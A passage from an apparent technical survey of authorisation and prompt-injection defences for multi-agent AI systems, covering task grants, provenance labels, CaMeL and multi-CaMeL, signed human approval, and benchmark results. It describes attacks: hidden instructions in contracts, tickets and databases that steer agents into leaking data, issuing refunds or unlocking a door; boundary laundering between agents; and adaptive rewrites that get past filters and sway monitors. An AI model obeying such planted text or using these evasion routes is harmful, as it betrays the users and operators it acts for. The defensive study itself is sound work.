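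It is too early to say which of these will last. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed that the request for a user's consent should name the specific agent, but the draft expired in February 2026. In August, *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) still described "fundamental mismatches" between agents' needs and OAuth.

### Tokens that holders can narrow themselves

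Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server at every step. With a macaroon, a type of token introduced in 2014, the holder can narrow the token without asking anyone. The issuing service computes a signature from a secret key $K$ and an identifier. Any holder can append a restriction $c$, called a caveat, and compute a new signature from the old one:

$$\sigma_0=\mathrm{HMAC}(K,\mathrm{id}),\qquad \sigma_{i+1}=\mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_i,c_{i+1}).$$

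HMAC turns a key and a message into a short code, from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. The holder passes on all the caveats but only the newest signature. The issuing service has $K$, so it can recompute the series of signatures and check that the request satisfies every caveat. An agent that receives a token limited to order 1182 can't remove the limit, because doing so requires the earlier signature, which the agent never received.

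An orchestrator could take a manager's token, add caveats limiting it to order 1182, a maximum of $40 and a lifetime of five minutes, then pass it to the refunds agent. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) compare standards and agent frameworks in *Delegation Without Trust*. They rate macaroons and Biscuit, a similar token, as fully supporting this kind of narrowing, and token exchange as only partially supporting it.

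Narrowing a token doesn't affect the copy the orchestrator keeps. An agent may also hold tokens from many requests and have its own service account, so it can still use the wrong credential. Some newer tokens work only for the holder of a particular key. This prevents a thief from using them, but it doesn't prevent the agent from choosing the wrong one, because the agent is the legitimate holder of every token it has.

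### Checking every action against a grant

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, take this choice away from the model. Agents only propose actions, and a program outside the model, called a reference monitor, allows or refuses each one. Before the agents start, another trusted program, the adapter, turns the user's task into a root grant. The grant names its holder and limits

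- the purpose of the work
- the labels of the data that the holder may move
- the operations it may perform
- the sinks, or places it may send data, such as an email address or a database field
- how many further levels of delegation can follow.

A final entry records whether someone has revoked the grant.

When an agent delegates work, the monitor creates a child grant only if it is narrower than the parent. Writing $p$, $L$, $O$, $S$ and $d$ for the five limits, the conditions are

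$$p'\preceq p,\quad L'\subseteq L,\quad O'\subseteq O,\quad S'\subseteq S,\quad d'<d,$$

where the primes mark the child's limits and $\preceq$ means "the same purpose or a part of it". Revoking a grant also revokes every grant descended from it.

In one example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to another agent. Someone has hidden an instruction in the contract to send its restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The formatting agent may try to obey, but its grant lets it send data only in the reply to the user, so the monitor blocks the transfer. On the support desk, a customer's root grant would not include issuing refunds, and no agent later in the chain could add that permission.

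Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling, summarising contracts, reviewing code and writing notes about customers. With scripted agents, the monitor blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. Each attack broke an explicit limit in the grant, so any correct implementation would have passed. A run over 517,401 real Enron emails was also an easy test, because the monitor reads only the labels on the emails, not their text.

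The trials with real models are better evidence that agents need a monitor. Of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44 of 45, and the monitor blocked every attempt. Stronger models would probably resist more often, but the monitor applies the same check to whatever a model proposes.

In longer conversations, Qwen2.5-7B could try again after a refusal. DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, and all 45 legitimate runs finished. All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the agent was supposed to post a comment that outsiders could read, so a compromised agent could put the secret in the comment.

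Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor that ignores content can prevent such leaks, because if it allows a harmless comment, it must also allow one containing a secret. Stopping the leak requires a filter that reads the comment. The filter they tried caught every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

A simple list of approved destinations did as well as DelegateGuard against a set of 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the authority already granted. Each defence let 3 through, compared with 18 with no defence. DelegateGuard did better when an agent sent the wrong data to an approved destination or kept working after the user had cancelled the task. It blocked all ten such attempts, while the list allowed them all.

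Each check took 1 to 2 microseconds, which is negligible beside a call to a language model. Writing good grants costs far more.

### A proof for the whole chain

DelegateGuard controls only the actions that pass through it. Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, works out what a system would need for that control to be complete. Let $q$ be a request, $e$ an effect such as a payment, and $(o,r)$ the operation and resource that the effect actually involves. The theorem is

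$$\mathrm{CausedBy}(e,q)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{realize}(e)=(o,r)\ \Longrightarrow\ (o,r)\in C_0(q).$$

In words, a request can't cause anything that lies outside the authority it started with.

Besides attenuation, the theorem assumes complete mediation and causal attribution. Complete mediation means that every effect must pass a verifier, with no other path to the resource. The verifier must check the resource the operation will actually touch, because a harmless-looking name can redirect to something else. Causal attribution means that the system assigns every effect to the request that caused it.

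The proof starts with a customer's request that causes a payment. Causal attribution places the payment in that request's chain. The verifier accepted the payment, so the chain had the authority for it at that step. Authority never grows along a chain, so the request must have had that authority from the start.

The limit is $C_0(q)$, which can be much smaller than $P(u)$. Suppose a manager asks only to see order 1182, and the refunds agent issues a refund anyway. Gallo's earlier definition of the confused deputy wouldn't cover this, since the manager has permission to issue refunds. The theorem rules out the refund because the manager didn't include refunds in this request. The same limit could have protected the ServiceNow admin whose request for a ticket summary led to a ticket being edited.

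Gallo also lets a request set a condition on which agents may take part, and later steps can tighten that condition but not loosen it. The shop could require that only its own agents handle a complaint, which would make an outside agent with an impressive card ineligible even if the router chose it. The receiving side checks the condition when an agent accepts the task, because the router may not have chosen an agent yet when the request is sent.

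Causal attribution is the harder assumption to meet. A customer's message might leave a note in a database, and hours later a background job might read it and start a new chain under its own account. The customer has caused what the job does, but no handover connects the customer to the job. Timers, queues and shared files create the same gap. Gallo acknowledges that the Tymshare case can have this gap too, since the customer's file name influenced a write that the compiler made under its own authority.

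Tracking how data spreads through the system or forbidding agents to keep anything between requests would close part of the gap, but neither would catch every hidden signal between programs. The theorem is still useful for diagnosis. If a request gains authority in a system that enforces attenuation, either something bypassed the verifier or the system assigned an effect to the wrong request.

### What agent frameworks enforce by default

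Common frameworks provide few of the controls needed to limit an agent to the requester's authority. Dantuluri and Sundi checked four products and specifications against eight requirements, including tracing authority to a person, narrowing it at each delegation, revoking it, and making access decisions outside the model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, met one fully and five partly. It supports short-lived tokens and restricts each one to a single server, but it doesn't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another.

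These findings concern default settings. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add their own checks. Dantuluri and Sundi ran attacks only on LangGraph, using a scripted agent instead of a model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills the gap they describe. However, they cite an independent audit in which Mellafe Zuvic reached the same conclusion about LangGraph.

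Deployed servers can also fall short of the specification. In a survey that Dantuluri and Sundi cite, Zhou and colleagues found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without authentication. Such a server can't apply the intersection rule because it can't identify the requester. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers that the researchers tested had at least one authentication flaw.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They also found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and contest it afterwards. Some products go further than the frameworks. ServiceNow's role masks, for example, intersect the user's roles with lists for the workflow, agent and tool, but they don't issue a new grant for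 each request.

Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker in about 160 lines of code to show that the missing checks are feasible. Each time an agent delegates a task, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and usable only by the receiving agent. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with 8,100 when all the agents shared one broad token. The larger number follows from the set-up, since the shared token allowed every action.

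In another test, the broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is clearly not what keeps developers from adding such checks. But Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tried it with a live model.

### Access control between agents

SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, checks which agents a request has passed through and how trustworthy they are, instead of calculating the requester's permissions.

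In Ji and colleagues' main example, a user installs a web search agent from an outside source. Its developer has hidden an instruction in its prompt to get the front door unlocked before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but it can message the smart-lock agent, which unlocks the door when asked. They demonstrated this attack on AIOS-AutoGen, and similar attacks also worked on standard AutoGen and AIOS-MetaGPT.

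SEAgent records each task as a graph showing how information has passed between users, agents, tools and databases. Each agent has a label, either trusted or unverified, and each tool has labels for properties such as its sensitivity. One policy forbids any path, however long, from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity. In the example, the path runs from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent blocks the call and warns the user.

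That case study is the only evidence that SEAgent protects one agent from another. SEAgent was also tested on two benchmarks that attack single agents through hostile tool results or poisoned databases. No attack succeeded against it on either benchmark, while on one of them, AgentDojo, 39% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent.

Ji and colleagues ran a multi-agent benchmark, but the benchmark simulated its tools, so the policies were not enforced. SEAgent met the goals of 74% of travel tasks and 63% of mortgage tasks, compared with 72% and 52% for an unprotected system. These figures don't show how often the policies would block legitimate work between agents.

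In the single-agent tests, the policies wrongly blocked about 5% of tasks that needed three or more tools, and none of the simpler ones. Both false alarms occurred after an agent had read Wikipedia, which was labelled unverified. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling it as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that would let strangers influence sensitive tools.

Ji and colleagues tested no policy that checks the user's permissions. The shop's dishonest customer would deal only with trusted agents, and SEAgent allows whatever no policy forbids, so the refund would go through. Checking only the requester's permissions would not stop the smart-lock attack, because the homeowner is allowed to unlock the door. A task grant would stop it, because a web search doesn't require the lock.

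### Requests that need more authority than the requester has

Under a strict reading of the intersection rule, the shop could never refund a customer automatically, because customers can't issue refunds. Yet some customers deserve refunds, and the refunds agent's job is to pay them.

The shop could solve part of this by listing what customers are entitled to trigger, as well as what they can do themselves. For example, every customer might be entitled to trigger a refund of up to $50 on their own order if the carrier has recorded the parcel as lost. The payment tool would check the carrier's record itself, so it wouldn't matter what the customer had persuaded the model to believe. This works when software can check the condition, but less well when someone has to judge whether a complaint is true, as with a broken kettle.

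In those cases, a person with more authority has to start a new chain. The refunds agent writes up the claim, a manager approves $40 for order 1182, and the payment runs under a grant limited to that amount and order. Gallo likewise allows authority to widen only through explicit reauthorisation or a new origin.

The approval has to come from outside the agents. If an agent can trigger it automatically, a customer's request can again lead to a payment the customer had no right to authorise. An attacker might also deceive the manager, as Lisichkin's forged review was meant to deceive Google's maintainers, so the approval screen should show the order record as well as the agent's summary.

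### Jobs with no user present

A nightly report or weekly payment run starts when nobody is logged in, so the system can treat whoever scheduled the job as its originating principal. For this case, Jones and colleagues allow the authorisation server to issue a refresh token, which lets a program obtain new access tokens while the user is away. A refresh token with all of a manager's permissions would be worth stealing, so the schedule should store a narrow grant instead.

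Alternatively, the job can have its own authority, which the July 2026 draft by Kasselman and colleagues lists separately from authority that a user delegates. This is reasonable for a job that reads only data the company controls. A job that pays queued refund claims is riskier because customers wrote the claims, and paying them under the job's own account would recreate the confused deputy problem. The queue should store each claim with the grant under which it arrived, much as Quire let Android apps save the chain of callers with a delayed request.

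### Permissions that change during a task

If a manager loses the right to issue refunds while an agent is still working on one, token exchange may let the agent keep that right for a while. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no close link between the old token and the new one, and they leave it to each implementation to pass on revocations. Short token lifetimes limit the delay. In their standard's example, the new token lasts one minute, so it could outlast the manager's permission by at most a minute.

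DelegateGuard responds faster because it checks the whole chain of grants before every action. Cancelling a task blocks the agent's next attempt, even if the agent resumes after hours in a queue. But this protection depends on someone revoking the grant. If an administrator removes the manager's role in a separate personnel system, the monitor will keep accepting the old grant unless the two systems share that information. Looking up the requester's permissions again before each payment would close this gap but require another call. None of these measures recovers a refund that has already been sent.

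### The work of writing grants

The intersection rule is only as accurate as the sets it combines. Tran-Truong and colleagues kept the monitor unchanged and tried eleven configurations of the adapter that writes the grants. With minimal grants, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. Adding one outside destination for convenience let 30 of them through. Grants can also be too narrow, and leaving out the operation for sending data blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

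Their adapter used ready-made templates, which are practical for five workflows but much harder to use for an assistant that people can ask for anything. Ji and colleagues had a language model label each tool and had people correct the labels. This is more manageable because a system's tools change less often than its users' requests.

A developer might also want a model to write the grant for each request. The wording of the request would then influence $T$, and a customer could describe a broken kettle in a way that leads the model to include a refund. The customer's own permissions would still block the payment, but a manager's would allow it. If the model grants too much for a manager's task, hostile text that the agent reads later could therefore exploit the excess permissions.

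## Protecting trusted users whose agents read hostile text

Limiting an agent to the requester's authority does little when the requester is trustworthy and the attack comes from something the agent reads. Suppose a customer writes a support ticket with hidden instructions to refund $480, and a manager asks the system to handle it. Both the manager and the refunds agent may issue refunds of up to $500, so the refund passes a permissions check. Similarly, ServiceNow's admin had the authority that the agents used when an attacker's ticket redirected them.

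### When a narrow task grant helps

A grant limited to the task stops any attack that needs permissions the task doesn't, such as one that seeks a refund when the manager asked only for a summary of the ticket. But if the manager asks the system to resolve the ticket, a refund may be the right outcome, so the grant has to allow one, and the agent decides whether to issue it by reading text from the person who wants the money.

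Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how much this matters. They sorted requests into three groups:

- Fully specified requests name the action and all its details, such as a change to a stated address.
- Parameter-open requests name the action but leave details to outside content, such as paying the bill in a certain file.
- Action-open requests leave the action itself to outside content, such as doing everything on an online to-do list.

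A standard injection against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 87.5% of action-open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. GPT-4o-mini is old and small, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern.

Filters were a poor defense. The researchers had a language model rewrite the hostile text over six rounds, based only on whether earlier attempts had succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on the GPT-4o-mini agent, let 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeed overall and 54.2% in the action-open group. When the user has asked for everything on a list, hostile text can pass as one more item and doesn't need to look like a command.

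Three defences that restrict the agent's actions (Progent, DRIFT and ROPE) kept attack success at or below 11% in every group. But on many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT permitted only tools that read data, so they would probably block an honest refund along with the dishonest one. ROPE, which shares some authors with *AutoDojo*, permits a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user.

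### Labelling each value with its source

ROPE relies on provenance tracking, which attaches a label to each value listing where it came from. When a program computes a new value, the value inherits the sources of everything that went into it:

$$S(f(v_1,\dots,v_n))=S(v_1)\cup\dots\cup S(v_n).$$

Software outside the model can then check sources as well as permissions. With $E$ as the effective authority from the intersection rule, and $A_i$ as the sources that the designer accepts for sensitive argument $v_i$, a call goes ahead only if

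$$(o,r)\in E\quad\text{and}\quad S(v_i)\subseteq A_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The shop might accept an order number only from the manager or the order database, and a refund amount only from the database. A $480 figure from the ticket would fail the check, even though the manager may approve refunds of that size. Surapani and colleagues describe the same combination as two graphs, one recording who delegated authority to whom and the other where content came from. The system has to check both graphs whenever an agent calls a tool.

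The choice of the next agent needs a label too. An orchestrator that has read the ticket bases its choice partly on the ticket, so the choice inherits the ticket's label. A rule against choosing agents based on low-trust text would therefore block that choice.

This rule can quickly stop all useful work, because everything an orchestrator writes after reading one untrusted page carries that page's label. Labels can only become less trusted as the task goes on, so *APPA* (2026) describes later steps as permanently stranded.

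The labels must also remain intact when one agent delegates to another. Tran-Truong and colleagues warn that an untrusted agent could declare its own labels, so a hijacked agent could mark hostile text as trusted. Trail of Bits recommends that the framework, not the model, extend each input's source record as the input moves between agents, and block calls that the record doesn't justify.

### CaMeL

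One way to avoid stranding the orchestrator is to keep untrusted text away from the model that plans. Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed it into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes it, CaMeL works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python.
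2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables without showing them to the privileged model.
3. If the program needs a detail from untrusted text, such as an order number, a quarantined model extracts it. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

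CaMeL's designers call the labels capabilities, but they are tags on data, not the unforgeable references that Hardy proposed.

If the manager's request leads to a program that reads a ticket and issues one refund, hostile text in the ticket can't add an email or a second refund. It could still change the amount of the planned refund, because the quarantined model reads the ticket. The policy in the last step has to prevent that.

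CaMeL is very secure on standard tests but fails to complete many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and that it completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for *SecureClaw*'s own system. This comparison comes from a competitor that adapted CaMeL's code, but Ma, Li and colleagues also found that CaMeL gave the best protection of the ten defences they tested and caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of five models.

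The losses are larger when a task requires a change of plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require one. They wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the buyer to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison. An undefended agent on GPT-4o completed 53%, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but that is weak evidence of security because CaMeL couldn't complete any of the tasks.

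CaMeL's tracking can also miss information that a program reveals by not doing something, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows. For example, a program might set a variable to "rich" and change it to "poor" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so the variable is never labeled secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high.

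Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that their own language doesn't leak in this way. Their agent, RANDORI, resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

### Carrying the labels between agents

CaMeL protects one agent, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a system can still be hijacked when every agent in it runs CaMeL. They asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The database that held the details also contained an instruction to send them to an outside email address.

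The agent that read the database and the orchestrator both kept to their plans, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hostile instruction and planned an extra email. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

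They also proved that this problem isn't limited to one system. The proof assumes that users can ask any agent to call one tool and use the result in a call to another. In any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted tool, some request will let untrusted data determine another agent's plan.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into two parts. The instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, can't depend on any tool result. Data from tools keeps its labels and travels separately, in named variables that this model can't read. The interpreter enforces the separation. For the shop, the instruction might be "refund the order in the variable", with the order number in the variable.

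To test the design, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialist agents under an orchestrator. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, out of 949 for each model and defence.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
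| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

When each agent ran CaMeL separately, every successful attack used boundary laundering. But this setup already stopped nearly all attacks, and the two strongest models resisted nearly all of them without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show much advantage for multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it than these results, because rewording an attack can't move tool data into the instruction if the interpreter works correctly. However, the prototype inherits the gap that Garby and colleagues found, so it may sometimes fail to keep the two separate.

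In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reductions were only 13.4 and 0.85 points, so they may continue to shrink as models improve.

Most of the failures occurred because the agents committed to a plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step if the data showed that one was necessary. In some cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the orchestrator's program continued without adjusting for the different dates.

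Multi-CaMeL would only partly protect the manager. The plan might be to issue a refund if the ticket reports a lost parcel. Hostile text couldn't bring in an agent outside the plan, but it could trigger the refund by reporting a lost parcel. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and their definition of security allows it. The text could also set the refund amount unless a policy checked where the figure came from. Multi-CaMeL can enforce such policies, but the researchers tested it without any, so the drawbacks of adding them are unknown.

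Two other designs from 2026 give agents more freedom. With *APPA*, an agent can start a disposable copy of itself to read an untrusted page. The copy returns a result in a fixed format, and the original agent keeps its trusted status. A yes-or-no answer about a lost parcel leaves no room for hidden instructions, though it can still be false. *SafeFlow* carries labels across the whole workflow and delays irreversible actions until a final check. It uses a language model for some planning and to reconstruct the context, so its decisions can vary between runs.

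Labels may also need to last longer than one task, because hostile text can remain in an agent's memory. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes GAAP, a system that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.

### Permission, purpose and source

A permission check asks whether the manager may issue a refund. The March 2026 framework by Siu and colleagues also asks what the refund is for and whose words led to it. It judges each action in context, which includes the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and memory, the state of the systems it uses, who has logged in, and who may access what. An action is secure only if it meets four conditions:

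- **Task alignment:** the user's objective is allowed, and the agent's work as a whole still serves it.
- **Action alignment:** this particular action serves the objective.
- **Source authorisation:** the instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source, such as a logged-in user.
- **Data isolation:** information goes only to places where its source may send it.

The manager has permission to issue refunds, so the hostile ticket doesn't fit Siu and colleagues' definition of a confused deputy. They would call it indirect prompt injection if the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the refund didn't serve the manager's objective, as when the manager wanted a summary. How the framework applies is less clear when the manager wanted the ticket resolved.

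The difficulty is an inconsistency in the framework. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to order ingredients for a recipe, and text on the recipe website specifies which of the user's payment methods to use. Siu and colleagues call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's objective, because only the user should choose how to pay. But their final formula accepts an instruction from source $s$ if

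$$s\in S_{\text{auth}}\ \lor\ H_a=1,$$

where $S_{\text{auth}}$ is the set of authenticated sources and $H_a=1$ means that the action serves the objective. The formula separately requires $H_a=1$ for every action, so this condition can never reject anything the others accept. It would allow the website to choose the payment method.

The stricter reading in the example is better for payments. A customer's ticket may reasonably affect whether the shop considers a refund, but it shouldn't determine the amount or where the money goes. The looser formula makes more sense for harmless details, such as an oven temperature in a recipe. A designer therefore has to decide which arguments are sensitive, as with the sets $A_i$ above.

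The framework doesn't provide a reliable way to tell whether an action serves the user. It also covers only one agent acting for one user, and leaves open how authority and context should pass between agents. Multi-CaMeL partly addresses this by keeping instructions and data separate.

### Fixed calls and separate teams

A simpler defence is a fixed list of which agents can call which, like the handoffs that developers declare in Microsoft's Agent Framework. The framework blocks any other call, regardless of what the agents have read.

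The designer has to check whole chains of calls as well as single calls, since an agent that can't call the refunds agent directly may still reach it through another agent. Trail of Bits also advises against loops between agents.

A fixed list prevents the orchestrator from responding to events that the designer didn't foresee, such as the database problem in Microsoft's service outage example. The list could allow the necessary calls in advance, but attackers could also use hostile text to trigger any call added for an unusual problem.

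Splitting agents into separate teams goes further by keeping those that read outside text away from those that can make payments or change records. This is less convenient because agents can no longer find help from the other team on their own. A manager who received a ticket summary from one team would have to start a new request with the other, and pasting in the whole ticket would defeat the purpose of separating them. The teams also need separate accounts and workspaces, since Google's agents could trigger one another through comments on a shared page.

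The separation can depend on the task instead of the agent. Trail of Bits suggests that a system with access to untrusted data should lose the ability to send information out. The shop's system could then open a web link from a customer or email a supplier, but couldn't do both in one task. The same rule would block an honest request to read a supplier's page and email a question about it.

### Approval that an agent can't forge

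Human approval leaves more room for unexpected plans because the agents can propose any action. The risk is that the person approves a description that doesn't match the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes binding the approval to the effect itself. At the shop, this could work as follows:

1. The refunds agent proposes a payment, and the payment service holds it.
2. Trusted software builds an approval card from the payment's actual details, such as $480 on order 1182. The agent doesn't write the card.
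3. The manager reviews the card on a separate device and signs those details with a key that the agents can't use.
4. The payment service checks the signature against the payment before releasing the money.

If an agent later changes the amount, the signature no longer matches. A claim that the manager has approved is useless without the signature.

The wording of the card matters because an agent's explanation can be persuasive. Earlier research found that agents' justifications made automated monitors more likely to approve actions that broke the rules. *Approve What, Exactly?* found, consistent with this, that building the card from the action's real effect largely removed the explanation's influence, even when the explanation stayed on the screen. The approvers in that study were language models, so the result doesn't show that a tired manager would read the card carefully.

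Requiring approval also prevents agents from finishing work when nobody is available to give it. The agents in *AgentDyn* stopped to ask for confirmation so often that they completed far fewer tasks, so Li and colleagues told them to continue without it. The shop could require approval only for refunds above a certain amount, but an attacker could then request many small refunds unless the shop also limited the total.

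### Four defences on one test system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested several defences together on a system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator directs five agents, which retrieve documents, run code, analyse results, check compliance and write the output. The attacker controls content that at least one agent reads, but not the agents themselves.

The study tested 14 attack routes with 50 hostile texts for each. Three routes go through the user's input, four through tool results, four through messages between agents, and three through the orchestrator's coordination. One of the three coordination attacks makes the orchestrator send work to an unsuitable agent. It succeeded 32% of the time when the only protection was instructions in the agents' prompts.

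They then added four defences. Agents sign their messages and attach a record of earlier contributors. Filters check messages entering or leaving each agent for commands, unexpected formats and excessive length. Each agent's credentials work only with the tools for its role. A separate monitor looks for unusual patterns of communication. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
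|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signed messages | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Filters | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Tools limited by role | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Communication monitor | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four defences | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Paul and Nandy report that overall success fell from 31.2% to 4.2% with all four defences. Averaging the table's rows, weighted by the number of routes, also gives 31.2% without defences, but it gives 3.2% rather than 4.2% with all four. The reduction is large either way.

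Some of the results are harder to explain. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent that has copied hostile text into its report will sign that report as usual. The attacker controls only content, so most hostile messages between agents should have valid signatures. Paul and Nandy say that agents reject unsigned messages, which doesn't explain why signing stopped about nine in ten of these attacks. The record of contributors might have helped, but Paul and Nandy don't describe a rule for using it. The filters also made no difference to messages between agents, which is odd because they were supposed to check every one.

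The attacks weren't adapted to the four defences. The researchers revised failed texts only to get past the instructions in the agents' prompts, then used a fixed set. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better. PIGuard's results in *AutoDojo* show how large the difference can be, at least for filters. Limits on tools should withstand adaptive attacks better, because new wording can't give an agent a credential it doesn't have.

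The test covered one system doing one kind of work, so it can't show how well the defences would perform elsewhere. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) are old, and for each route the researchers reported the highest success rate among the three. The starting figure of 31.2% is therefore closer to a worst case than to any one model's average. The test supports a more modest conclusion, that defences can cover different routes, since no single defence reduced all four columns to low levels.

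Paul and Nandy don't report how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed. They put the added delay at 225 milliseconds for a workflow with 15 internal messages, and the filter's false alarm rate at 2.3%. If that rate applied independently to each message, the filter would wrongly flag at least one message in

$$1-(1-0.023)^{15}\approx 29\%$$

of such workflows. Whether this would stop the work depends on what happens to a flagged message.

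The study also counts an attack as successful when an agent acts outside its permitted scope. If a hostile ticket obtained a $480 refund through the manager's request, the refunds agent would still be acting within its scope, so the study would not count the attack under this measure.
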